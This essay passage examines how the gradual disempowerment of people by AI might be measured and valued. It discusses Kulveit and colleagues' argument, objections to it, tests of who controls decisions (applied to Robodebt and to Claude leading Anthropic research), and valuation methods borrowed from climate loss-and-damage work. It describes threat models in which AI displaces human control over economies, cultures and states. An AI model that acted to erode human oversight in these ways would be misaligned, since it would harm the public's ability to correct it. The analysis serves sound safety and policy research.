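The fullest argument that whole societies could lose control in this way is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They begin by observing that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People secure this partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because these systems can't work without them. The authors think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

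AI could remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly all mental work, there may be little other work to move to. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions would lose business to those that don't, and states would face the same pressure from rival states.

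People now make most of the goods and services in the economy, and they also buy most of them. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because her own work is useful to somebody. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

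Culture has always depended on people to pass on ideas and customs, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep such a belief going. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, which has done only minor harm. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, later AI models learned from the posts, and some models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

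States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Officials could also refuse orders they found monstrous. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and can therefore give its citizens less attention.

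Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, of which £80 billion comes from taxes on what ordinary people earn and spend. If a tenth of them stop working and spending for a year in protest, the government loses about £8 billion. Later, AI companies pay £90 billion of the £100 billion and ordinary people pay the remaining £10 billion, so the government loses only about £1 billion from the same protest. Everyone still has a vote, and public services may be better than before, but the government has much less reason to listen to people between elections.

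Having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income would use one system to correct another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens would come to depend on the government for income just as the government stopped depending on their taxes. Damage can also spread from one system to another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same. People and organisations following their ordinary incentives would be enough to cause all this, even if no AI system wanted power.

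The paper distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today, and every economic indicator could be rising, but they have less and less say in what happens. The paper compares this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever, yet remain marginal within modern states. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic necessities, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

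### Measuring influence in the economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to track human influence.

| System | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Economy | Shares of GDP going to labour and to AI, with AI counted separately from capital; share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; scale of AI spending without supervision; distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
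| Culture | Share of widely consumed content made mainly by people; number and depth of relationships between people and AI; changes in how culture passes from person to person; ability of AI to persuade people or create ideologies |
| State | Complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can understand them; role of AI in courts, policy-making and security; how well elections and other democratic methods still influence outcomes |

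They also want early warnings of losses that spread between systems, for example by tracking the part AI plays in lobbying.

Most of these metrics measure delegation rather than loss of control. Suppose an AI system drafts half of a country's laws, but members of parliament understand every clause and often amend them. AI's role in policy-making has grown a great deal, but parliament may be as much in control as it ever was. The complexity of laws has the opposite problem, since tax codes became unreadable without AI. The best proposed metric is probably the influence of elections on outcomes, but it is also one of the hardest to measure. The paper lists the difference between helpful assistance and harmful displacement as an open research question.

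Studies of individual users cannot fill the gap either. Sharma and colleagues, who counted risky conversations with a chatbot, describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than the form they measured. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion in its discussion of military systems. Even in that narrower field, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Repeated measurements over a long period might then reveal it before the worst effects arrive.

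### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The argument depends on AI improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that this progress will be uninterrupted. Kulveit and colleagues say that no sudden leap is necessary, but they still assume a long series of small advances. If progress stopped well short of that point, the case for a permanent loss of human influence would be much weaker. Smaller losses would still be possible, because a council can lose control of its housing list even with today's AI.

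Another objection is that people would still hold political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a type of human-owned company through which AI agents would act. It responds to the worry that such companies would speed up disempowerment by pointing out that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that people can keep the vote while its influence declines, because politicians may rely on AI for advice about what to pass, how to write it and even what the existing law is. Both could be right, since people would have the power to regulate AI but might find it harder to use each year.

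The comparison with oil states is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one. Institutions built when the state needed its people may last well after that need has gone, especially if people expect them to. But oil never replaced Norway's police, judges and civil servants, whereas the argument about AI concerns those jobs as well as tax revenue.

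The baseline is also a problem. Kulveit and colleagues call today's systems "fairly aligned" with what people want but don't say how they would measure this. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in 2014 that average citizens had little independent influence on US policy, while economic elites and organised interests had a great deal. Other researchers dispute this. If the result is even partly right, the public had already lost some of its control to other people before AI could take it, and a measurement that starts today would miss that loss.

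*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will lose it permanently. A low value on the scale implies a permanent loss only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. The scale depends on value judgments about which kinds of influence matter, and a single number does not show how influence is shared among people.

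Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how people could lose the means of restoration. He imagines governments after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. These governments repeatedly move money and staff from long-term planning to crises that attract attention. Experts leave, and officials rely more on AI and find it harder to challenge its advice. Once expertise falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any institution is willing to spend.

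In Sahoo's simulations, institutions fell below the threshold in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if they had procedures for contesting AI decisions. These periods come from the model's assumptions, not from observations of any government, so they should not be used as forecasts. But the threshold is plausible on a small scale, for example in a profession where nobody is left to teach a skill.

### Three tests of control

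Writers on AI use "loss of control" in different ways, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the discussion as diverse and divided. It covers an account by Bales that distinguishes AI systems that exercise power over people, systems that undermine people's ability to get what they want, and systems that take over the main role in determining humanity's future. These distinctions are useful to philosophers, but an auditor visiting a council needs something simpler. The three questions below are a suggestion, not an established standard.

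1. Who decides? It is not enough for an official to sign the decision. She must know enough about it to have a reason to refuse.
2. Who can reverse the decision? The answer should include how long this takes, because a family that has lost its home gains little from a correction two years later.
3. Who could carry out the function without the system? The best evidence is a recent trial in which somebody actually did so.

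The auditor should ask each question about the public as well as the institution, because officials can fully control a system that leaves everyone else with no control.

In 2016, Australia's government automated the recovery of welfare overpayments in a well-documented scheme that became known as Robodebt. It used data matching and simple arithmetic, not AI in the current sense. Software compared the yearly income in a person's tax record with the income that person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures did not match and the person supplied no better evidence, the software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

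Averaging could give badly wrong results for people with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have been earning while she claimed. Before automation, officials often checked such cases with employers. Under Robodebt, she had to find her old payslips and show that she did not owe the money.

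In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way had no proper legal basis, and in 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023 as neither fair nor legal.

Ministers and officials, not a machine, controlled Robodebt. They chose the method and could have ended the scheme at any time, but the people who received the letters lost control. Robodebt is therefore a poor example of gradual disempowerment, but it shows why "who decides?" needs one answer for the government and another for the people affected. It also left plenty of dated evidence, including letters, complaints and a court case, which a slower loss of control might not.

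The other case comes from the AI company Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervise this work. Anthropic measured the share itself, using its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders have good reason to treat the number with caution.

| Test | Robodebt | Claude at Anthropic |
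|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Ministers and officials chose the method, and software applied it. Recipients had no say in the method | People supervise, but the figure does not show how often they change what Claude proposes |
| Who can reverse it? | The government could, and did so after a court case. Recipients needed old pay records | Presumably the company's managers. The public has no direct say |
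| Who could do it without the system? | Officials, though for far fewer cases | Probably the present staff, but the figure does not test this |

Even if the 26 per cent is accurate, it measures how much work was delegated to Claude, not whether people could take it back. A similar metric that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, has the same weakness. People still led nearly all of Anthropic's research in February, so most of them are very unlikely to have forgotten how to lead it by August. A company where Claude led 80 per cent of the work, but whose researchers regularly completed projects without it, might have lost less control than one where Claude led 26 per cent and nobody could take over.

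The figure would be more informative alongside a yearly exercise in which a few teams carried out a project without Claude. But the exercise would take research time that a company competing with rivals might be reluctant to give up.

### Where control differs from land

Land has an area and a border, so a surveyor can measure its loss by mapping the same coast twice and subtracting one area from the other. Institutional control has no comparable unit. If Claude leads 26 per cent of a company's research, that figure does not measure how much control the company has lost, because the most important decision of the year might fall within that 26 per cent or outside it.

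The lack of a border also makes it harder to follow the advice of Fankhauser and colleagues to recognise a loss without valuing it. Everyone can see when an island has gone, but if a council's experienced staff retire one at a time over ten years, there may be no single day on which the council loses control of its housing list. Because gradual loss of control has no single defining event, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes, somebody has to test for it.

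Habitability is a closer match to institutional control than territory is, because it too can decline without crossing a clear boundary. But climate researchers have identified five things habitability depends on: safe land, fresh water, food, secure settlements and infrastructure, and a workable economy. They can measure most of these, and they know roughly what happens when one fails. There is no agreed list of this kind for institutional control. The three tests are at best a start, and two auditors could easily disagree about how much an official must understand before she counts as the person who decides.

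The biggest difference is that institutions can take back powers they have given away. Australia ended Robodebt, and a council can cancel a software contract, whereas a submerged atoll will not return on any timescale that matters to its people. But some damaged land can be recovered, and the UNFCCC paper reports that dykes in Senegal have kept salt out and allowed farmers to reclaim land for rice. Some delegated powers, in turn, could be very hard to recover if the staff have gone and the records describe only how to operate the software.

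Most institutions can replace what they have lost. If a council's staff have forgotten how to rank families for housing, the council can hire someone from a neighbouring council to teach them, unless staff there have also lost the skill after ten years of using the same system. In the Fijian settlement of Togoru, by contrast, the sea is taking a burial ground, and no other village's graves could replace it.

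## Ways of valuing a loss that has no market price

No payment could replace the graves at Togoru, but a government that can afford only one sea wall has to decide whether to build it there or somewhere else. Fankhauser and colleagues use "valuation" for any comparison of this kind, whether or not it involves money. They sort the methods available to climate planners into four families: economic valuation, multicriteria analysis, composite indices, and qualitative or semi-quantitative tables. The families differ mainly in how much an analyst adds up before a decision-maker sees the result. The AI examples below use invented figures, except where they report a study.

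### Prices inferred from behaviour

Economic valuation multiplies the change in the quantity of something by its price. If no market sets a price, economists have to estimate a "shadow price". *Revealed preference* methods base the estimate on what people do. Economists can compare the rents of similar flats in clean and polluted districts, add up what visitors spend to reach a lake, or count what families spend on avoiding or treating an illness. Fankhauser and colleagues cite a study by Reddy and Behera, who compared two villages in southern India, one with water polluted by industry. They put the cost of the pollution at US$53 a year for each household. Most of this cost was non-economic, and they measured that part by sick days and medical treatment.

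These methods can capture some losses of agency. If a bank replaces its telephone line with a chatbot, and some customers take a £4 bus ride to talk to a clerk instead, talking to a person is worth at least £4 to them, plus their time. Wages may also provide evidence. If a translator turns down a job that pays £3,000 a year more because she would have to start from AI drafts, she seems to value working by hand at £3,000 a year or more, unless she also prefers the hours or colleagues at her current job.

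Spending on keeping a skill is harder to interpret. In the radiation-oncology study, one planner made at least one plan a week without AI. If that took two extra hours at £40 an hour, it would cost £80 a week, but the hospital would pay, so the figure would be weak evidence of what the skill is worth to her. It would also leave out the skill's value to patients who might need her during an outage.

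Revealed preference needs an alternative that people can pay for, so it works worst where people have the least choice. When a hospital offers only an AI interpreter, for example, a patient who badly wants a human one cannot show this by spending money.

### Prices from surveys

*Stated preference* methods avoid this problem by asking people about choices they have not faced. In contingent valuation, the survey describes a change and asks what people would pay for it. In a choice experiment, people choose between packages that differ in several features, and the economist estimates the value of each feature from many such choices. Suppose patients can choose a £20 appointment in which an AI system makes the diagnosis, or a £30 appointment in which a doctor also reviews it. If half choose each, the typical patient values the review at about £10.

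Schaap, a researcher at Radboud University, used a choice experiment to study whether people accept automated decisions. Both control and practical benefits mattered, but people weighed them differently depending on the context. A price for control over one kind of decision would therefore be a poor guide to the price for control over another.

The wording of the question also matters. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asks people what they would pay for AI agents to carry out particular tasks at work and in everyday life. Their answers put a price on delegation, not on the control they keep. Someone who would pay £10 a month to have her tax return done may value control over her money a great deal and just dislike filling in forms. Someone who would pay nothing may want control, distrust the AI, or be short of money. Many participants preferred a mixed arrangement, in which AI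 did much of the work and they kept oversight or the final decision.

Another weakness of such surveys is that nobody has to pay. Fankhauser and colleagues think much of the scepticism about hypothetical payments is justified, but they note that officials in many countries have scrutinised and accepted the results. In 1993, for example, a United States government agency endorsed surveys for valuing the environmental damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

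Original surveys are expensive, so analysts often borrow a price from an earlier study, a method economists call benefit transfer. Quah and Chia used this method to estimate that an increase in air pollution in Singapore caused about US$3.75 billion in damage to health, or roughly 2 per cent of the country's gross national product in 2009. They had to assume that people in Singapore had preferences similar to those of the people in the original studies. The error grows as the two situations become less alike, and no well-studied situation closely resembles a council that has lost control of its housing list.

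### The price of a death

The most influential shadow price is the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra £500 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. On average, the added risk will kill one of them each year, and together they are paid £5 million a year for taking it. The value of a statistical life is then £5 million, although no worker has agreed to die for that sum.

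Economists have used this price to include deaths in the cost of climate change. Newman and Noy (2022), in *The Global Climate-Change-Attributed Costs of Extreme Weather*, collected studies that estimate how much of the risk of a particular heatwave, flood or storm is due to climate change. If that share is 60 per cent for a heatwave that killed 1,000 people, they attribute 600 of the deaths to climate change. They then extrapolated to events without such studies. The version published in 2023 estimated the cost at US$143 billion a year over twenty years, 63 per cent of it from deaths.

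National Observer (2023) reports that Newman and Noy's estimate had an uncertainty range of US$60 billion to US$230 billion and valued each death at about US$7 million, an average of figures used by the American and British governments. These numbers imply about 13,000 deaths a year. If Newman and Noy had used half that value for a life, their total would have been almost a third lower, at about US$98 billion, for the same number of deaths.

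Newman and Noy gave every death the same value, whatever the victim's country. This helps explain why 2008, when Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar, was among the costliest years in their estimate. Property damage was greater in 2005 and 2017, when hurricanes hit the United States, where buildings are worth more. Fankhauser and colleagues warn that the value of a statistical life depends on the income of the people whose choices economists observe. If Newman and Noy had set a separate value for each country based on income, the deaths in Myanmar would have counted for much less, which is hard to reconcile with an equal right to life.

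Their total also leaves out many losses. According to the World Economic Forum's *Climate change is costing the world $16 million per hour* (2023), they had data on heatwave deaths only for Europe, and did not include trauma or lost access to education. Lost agency is harder to count than deaths, which are among the easiest losses to count. Hardly any employer knows how many of its staff can still do their work without AI, so an economist who knew the right price for lost agency would still have no quantity to multiply it by.

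### Experiments that price control

Researchers have come closer to pricing control in laboratory experiments, where people give up real money to keep it. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. According to an earlier version of the paper (2012), participants first saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would get it right. They then chose between two bets, each paying $20 for a correct answer.

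Suppose a woman thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of answering her question correctly and her partner has a 65 per cent chance of answering his. By her estimates, betting on herself is worth $12 on average and betting on him is worth $13. If she still bets on herself, she gives up an expected $1 to have her earnings depend on her own answer. The researchers asked for her estimates first, so they could separate this preference from overconfidence.

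Participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of decisions, compared with the 56.4 per cent that would be expected if they had wanted only to maximise their earnings. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of the expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

Individual premiums varied widely around this average. In the 2012 version, the most common premium was zero, a little over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some would pay to avoid control. The true premium may be higher than measured, because participants saw their own estimates when they bet, which made it obvious that they were giving up money. A separate group that made no estimates bet on themselves significantly more often.

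*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a method for measuring the intrinsic value of the right to decide separately from its instrumental value. The right has instrumental value if holding it leads to better results, and intrinsic value if people want it for its own sake. For example, if a manager is indifferent between making a decision herself, with expected earnings of £90, and delegating it, with expected earnings of £100, the right to decide has an intrinsic value of £10 to her, setting aside any difference in risk. The study found that the large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond their instrumental benefit.

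These results matter for lost agency because they contradict the idea that people who get equally good results from an AI system have lost nothing. Many people will pay for control even when it brings them no better result. But they may pay a different premium to keep control from a machine than from a human partner. *Delegating in the Age of AI*, by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, reports two experiments with real incentives, on hiring and forecasting, that offered participants a human agent and an AI agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew the agents performed better, but were more willing to delegate to the AI. This suggests that people dislike giving up decisions in general, and that distrust of AI accounts for less of their reluctance than one might expect.

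Some people will put in extra effort, rather than money, to keep control. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied negotiations in which people could have AI advise them or negotiate for them. Those who preferred an adviser mostly said they wanted to keep full control, although this meant more thinking. The researchers call this a control premium, but they proposed that interpretation after the experiment and did not measure people's need for autonomy.

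None of these experiments measured the monetary value of a lost skill. Participants in the quiz could answer questions equally well whichever bet they chose, and none had lost years of practice because a partner always answered. The experiments did not value institutional control either, since participants decided about their own earnings and were not accountable to a public. Multiplying a country's wages by 8 per cent would give a large figure for the value of agency, but it would be a benefit transfer from $20 quiz bets to entire careers.

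### Scope, income and lost practice

A price for agency should depend on how much agency is at stake. Economists call it insensitivity to scope when people would pay about the same to protect a little of something as a lot of it. They can test for this by asking separate groups about different amounts. For example, a water company could ask one group of customers what they would pay to have five operators who can run the plant by hand, ask a second group about ten, and ask a third about fifty. If all three groups offer £20 a year, they may be expressing general approval of skilled staff.

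But equal answers can be reasonable. If the company needs ten operators in an emergency, sensible customers would pay more for ten than for five, but perhaps no more for fifty, since fifty are hardly safer than ten. An analyst has to know what the skill is for before using the test. The experiment by Owens and colleagues cannot show whether the control premium grows with the stakes, because every bet paid the same $20.

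Income affects the price of agency as it affects the price of a life. If a man on £12,000 a year and a woman on £100,000 would each give up 1 per cent of their income to have a human official decide their appeals, he would offer £120 and she would offer £1,000. A government that protects human decisions wherever people offer most will protect them for the rich first, although the man may depend far more on the official's decision.

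When people are asked how much money they would accept to give up the human official, their answers are not limited by their income. But this question treats the official as something they already have a right to, while asking how much they would pay treats the official as something they have to buy. Choosing between the questions therefore means taking a position on who owns the control, which an economist cannot do on technical grounds alone.

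People who have already lost agency may also pay less to keep what remains. Suppose a woman in the quiz experiment will give up at most $1.20 to bet on herself. She thinks she has a 65 per cent chance of answering correctly and her partner has 70 per cent, so betting on herself costs her $1, and she does it. After a year of letting AI answer such questions, she puts her own chance at 50 per cent and her partner's still at 70. Betting on herself would now cost $4, so she bets on her partner. Her preference has not changed, as with the woman who stopped writing her own letters, but an observer could not tell that from her bets alone.

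The method of Owens and colleagues would detect this, because it records what she believes about her chances. It would not help if her desire for control had also adapted to her dependence, because the premium would have fallen and the amount would not show why. The bias may sometimes be upward. Someone who has received a false debt letter from an automated system would probably pay more for a human official than someone who has never needed one. An employer who wants to use such prices should at least ask staff for them before introducing an AI system and again later, and publish both sets of answers.

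If no estimate seems reliable, an analyst can calculate how large the missing value would have to be to change the decision. Fankhauser and colleagues call this amount the *switching value*. Suppose an AI system saves a council £200,000 a year but leaves the 5,000 families on its housing list unable to get an explanation from an official. The council should reject the system if being able to get an explanation is worth more than £40 a year to the average family. Councillors may find it easier to judge whether the value is above £40 than to estimate it exactly. The calculation still assumes that an explanation has some equivalent in money, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks the two are incomparable.

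### A benefits agency and its weights

Multicriteria analysis can compare options without shadow prices. Decision-makers choose criteria, score every option against each one, and weight each criterion by its importance. They then add up the weighted scores. They can use the totals to compare these options with one another, but not with anything outside the analysis.

Many of the poorest countries have used this method to plan for climate change. Zambia's planners scored 39 possible projects from 1 to 9 on 14 indicators, such as health and economic growth, and weighted the economy, the environment and society equally. Ten projects became immediate priorities, with early warning systems among the top three. Planners in Bangladesh lacked the data for a cost-benefit analysis, which is partly why they used similar methods to narrow more than 40 projects to 15.

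Suppose a benefits office has three options for using AI to decide claims. Its managers score each option from 0 to 100 on savings and on retained agency, meaning how far officials can still decide claims and claimants can still challenge decisions. Retained agency has weight w, and savings has weight 1 − w.

| Option | Savings | Retained agency | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides all claims | 100 | 10 | 100 − 90w |
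| AI drafts decisions, officials decide | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Officials decide, AI does the paperwork | 20 | 90 | 20 + 70w |

Full automation has the highest total if the weight w is below about 0.44. AI drafts are best between 0.44 and about 0.57, and AI paperwork is best above that. The method provides no way to choose w, so a manager who sets it at 0.4 would automate everything, while a colleague who sets it at 0.6 would leave the AI only the paperwork.

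Choosing a weight also puts a price on agency, even if the manager considers it improper to price agency. Suppose 100 points on savings stand for £10 million a year, so each point is worth £100,000. Moving from full automation to AI drafts costs 40 points of savings, or £4 million, and gains 50 points of agency. A manager who prefers AI drafts therefore values each point of agency at £80,000 or more. Moving from AI drafts to AI paperwork costs another £4 million but gains only 30 more points, which works out at about £133,000 per point.

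The scores need as much scrutiny as the weights, because nobody can measure retained agency precisely and a ten-point difference could eliminate AI drafts, the compromise option. If the managers gave AI drafts 50 for retained agency instead of 60, that option's total would be 60 − 10w. All three options would then score 55 at w = 0.5, and AI drafts would not be the outright winner at any weight.

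Fankhauser and colleagues note that the process can lack legitimacy, since a small group usually chooses the weights and does not try to represent the population. This is especially awkward here because the managers would get the savings, while claimants would lose most of the control. Including claimants in the group would help but would not make them agree on a weight.

The managers could also set a minimum, for example by rejecting any option that scores below 30 on retained agency. This would rule out full automation no matter how much money it saves, as a right to a human decision would. They would still have to choose the minimum, but they could defend it to the public more easily than a weight of 0.44.

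### Composite indices

A composite index also combines scores and weights, but it compares places or groups instead of options. The WorldRiskIndex, from the United Nations University and a group of aid organisations, ranks 173 countries by the risk that natural events will lead to disaster. It has four components: exposure to hazards, susceptibility to harm, capacity to cope in the short term, and capacity to adapt in the long term. The researchers convert several indicators for each component to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them using weights based on statistical analysis and a survey of experts. In the 2012 edition, 8 of the 15 countries at highest risk were island states.

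A health ministry could build a similar index for hospitals that use AI. It might measure exposure as the share of diagnoses that involve an AI system, and susceptibility as the share of doctors who trained with AI from the start. It might measure coping as the number of doctors who can work safely through an outage, and adaptation as the time set aside for practice. The index could show the ministry which hospitals to visit first, but a high score would indicate only a risk of losing agency.

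An index can also hide a loss that affects everyone. One common way to convert a score is

converted score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

Suppose doctors at three hospitals average 90, 80 and 70 on a test taken without AI. The converted scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. Five years later the averages are 60, 50 and 40, but the converted scores are the same, so the index hasn't changed even though every hospital has lost a lot of skill. The ministry can avoid this by keeping the highest and lowest scores from the first year as fixed points. The later scores would then be −0.5, −1 and −1.5, and the index would show the decline.

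### Tables without a total

Most environmental assessments describe each effect in a table, without combining them, and leave the comparison to decision-makers. Britain's climate change risk assessment covered hundreds of risks in this way. It expressed some in pounds and others in natural units, such as the area of land affected or the number of people harmed. Analysts then rated each risk low, medium or high, relying on expert judgment where they had no figures, and separately rated their confidence and how urgently the government needed to act.

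The benefits agency could replace its scores for savings and retained agency with a table like this one, which uses natural units.

| After five years | AI decides | AI drafts, officials decide | AI does the paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving per year | £10 million | £6 million | £2 million |
| Officials in every 100 who can decide a claim unaided | 5 | 60 | 95 |
| Average time to correct a wrong refusal | 12 weeks | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
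| Confidence in these forecasts | Low | Medium | High |

A single score for retained agency would hide that claimants get the fastest corrections when AI drafts the decisions, but officials keep more skill when it does only the paperwork. A claimant might reasonably prefer AI drafts, while a manager worried about outages might prefer limiting AI to paperwork. The table lets them see that they disagree about whether fast corrections matter more than officials' skill.

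This method is cheap and relatively transparent, but it leaves the hardest part to the decision-maker, who may be inconsistent or biased. A minister under pressure to cut spending will probably remember the £10 million better than the 5 officials. A table can also omit effects. Critics of the British assessment said it did not adequately cover risks to the country from climate impacts abroad. Similarly, the agency's table has no row for claimants who give up before appealing.

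### What a unit of agency would need

Health economists have largely solved one problem that looks similar. They needed to compare illnesses that kill people with illnesses that disable them, without putting either in money. Their answer was the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, which represents one lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with the condition × disability weight

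Years of life lost are the years between a person's death and an ideal life expectancy. If that expectancy is 85, someone who dies at 60 loses 25 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Someone else who lives for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.3 loses 3 DALYs, so together the two people lose 28. The World Health Organization uses DALYs to measure the burden of disease worldwide. It estimated that climate change caused 0.2 per cent of all deaths in 2004 but 0.4 per cent of all DALYs. The second share is probably larger because many of the victims were young or had long illnesses, which a count of deaths would miss.

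Health officials use the DALY widely, although it has critics, who object especially to how researchers set the disability weights. Much of its success comes from features of health: everyone's life can be measured in years, an ideal life expectancy provides a common baseline, and doctors already record deaths and diseases.

A comparable unit might be a year of lost agency. Suppose a woman cannot get an explanation of her benefits for two years, and that loss has a weight of 0.1. She loses 0.2 years of agency. A nurse who cannot do a manual procedure without AI for ten years, with a weight of 0.02, also loses 0.2 years. But few people would feel confident that the two losses are equal, or know how to correct the weights if they were not.

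Agreement on weights would be hard to reach. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked people to rate how well AI answers supported human agency, individual raters agreed only weakly with the average of the others. Agency also has no counterpart to an ideal life expectancy. A child who depends on her parents hasn't lost the agency of an adult, and nobody can say how much control over public decisions a citizen would ideally have.

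A unit based on individual years would fit institutional control particularly badly. Fankhauser and colleagues raise a similar objection to measuring social capital, the networks and shared norms that help people cooperate. They call it a misconception to treat social capital as a countable resource, since its value comes from how its parts connect. Similarly, if a council has ten officials who can each do one step of an old procedure, but none who knows how the steps fit together, adding up their skills would greatly overstate the council's control.

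Narrower units seem more realistic. If the water company needs ten operators who can run the plant by hand and has seven for three years, the shortfall is nine operator-years. Calculating this requires a practical test and an agreed minimum, but no weights. The unit would be useless for comparing operators with solicitors or claimants, but the company doesn't need that comparison to decide whether to train three more people.

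### Several metrics

Economists have roughly estimated the total non-economic loss from climate change in monetary terms, but the UNFCCC advises policymakers to use several metrics instead of a single number for a detailed assessment. For example, officials can separately report deaths, disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) and the number of displaced people.

For AI, this would mean reporting how many staff can work unaided, how long it takes to reverse a decision, and how people value the control they have kept or lost, without adding the results together. The main danger is that an organisation will pick the metrics that make it look good. Biodiversity researchers also have to choose, from an even larger set of metrics. One European programme selected 26 indicators from about 200 candidates. An agency would find it harder to drop a falling metric if it chose its metrics before buying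 an AI system and then reported all of them every year.

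## Compensation, recognition and responsibility

An agency that published such figures every year would record its losses, but nobody would have to pay for them or repair them. A category of loss can justify paying the people who suffered the loss, give someone a reason to repair or prevent it, or simply record that it happened. If the sea takes part of a burial ground, for example, a government could pay the families, build a wall around the remaining graves, or publish the names of the dead whose graves were lost.

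Payment, repair and a record each need different evidence. Before a court orders a payment, it usually has to know who caused the loss and how much to award. An engineer building a flood wall has to know where the water will come next. Publishing a list of names requires only the names. Both the cause and the amount are hard to establish for lost agency, so it matters a lot whether people want payment, repair or a record.

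### Averting, minimising and addressing a loss

Article 8 of the Paris Agreement refers to averting, minimising and addressing loss and damage but does not define these terms. Averting a loss usually means preventing it altogether, mostly by cutting emissions. Minimising it means making it smaller, for example with a sea wall. Addressing it covers any response to the loss that still happens, and payment is only one such response.

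*A climate loss and damage fund that works*, a policy brief from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests official apologies, long-term counselling, school lessons about what a community has lost, and mourning ceremonies like the one Icelanders held for the glacier Okjökull. Where fishing or farming is no longer viable, governments could retrain the people who depended on it.

Retraining may give a fisher a new living, counselling may ease grief, and a ceremony lets people acknowledge a loss that nobody can undo. But a government may choose the cheapest response and treat the matter as closed. An apology for drowned graves is worth little to a family that also needs a house, and perhaps nothing if the government goes on neglecting the sea wall.

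### The award at Timber Creek

Australia's highest court has set a monetary value on cultural loss. Native title is the legal recognition of rights that Indigenous Australians hold in land under their own laws and customs. Between 1980 and 1996, the government of the Northern Territory granted land and built public works on 127 hectares in the town of Timber Creek. These acts impaired or extinguished the native title of the Ngaliwurru and Nungali Peoples. The Native Title Act 1993 entitles native title holders to compensation "on just terms" for such acts, and the two peoples claimed it in 2011.

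Both sides accepted that compensation should cover cultural loss but disagreed about the amount. According to the Northern Land Council's *Compensation awarded in Timber Creek in Australian first*, the Territory's government argued for 10 per cent of the land's economic value, or about A$64,000. The governments' lawyers also went through the town block by block and argued that losing title to the blocks had not directly caused the people's pain.

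In *Northern Territory of Australia v Mr A. Griffiths (Deceased)* (2019), the High Court of Australia rejected this approach and upheld the trial judge's award of A$1.3 million for cultural loss. The table's figures come from the Māori Law Review's *Northern Territory v Mr A. Griffiths (deceased) and Lorraine Jones* (2019).

| | Trial judge | High Court |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | A$512,400 (80% of the land's freehold value) | A$320,250 (50%) |
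| Interest on economic loss | A$1,488,261 | A$910,100 |
| Cultural loss | A$1,300,000 | A$1,300,000 |
| Total | A$3,300,661 | A$2,530,350 |

The economic award fell by more than a third, but the cultural award stayed the same because the judges had not derived it from the price of the land. They identified the government's acts, then the peoples' connection with the land under their own laws and customs, and then how those acts, singly and together, had affected that connection. They gave weight to the loss being permanent and shared by the whole community, including later generations.

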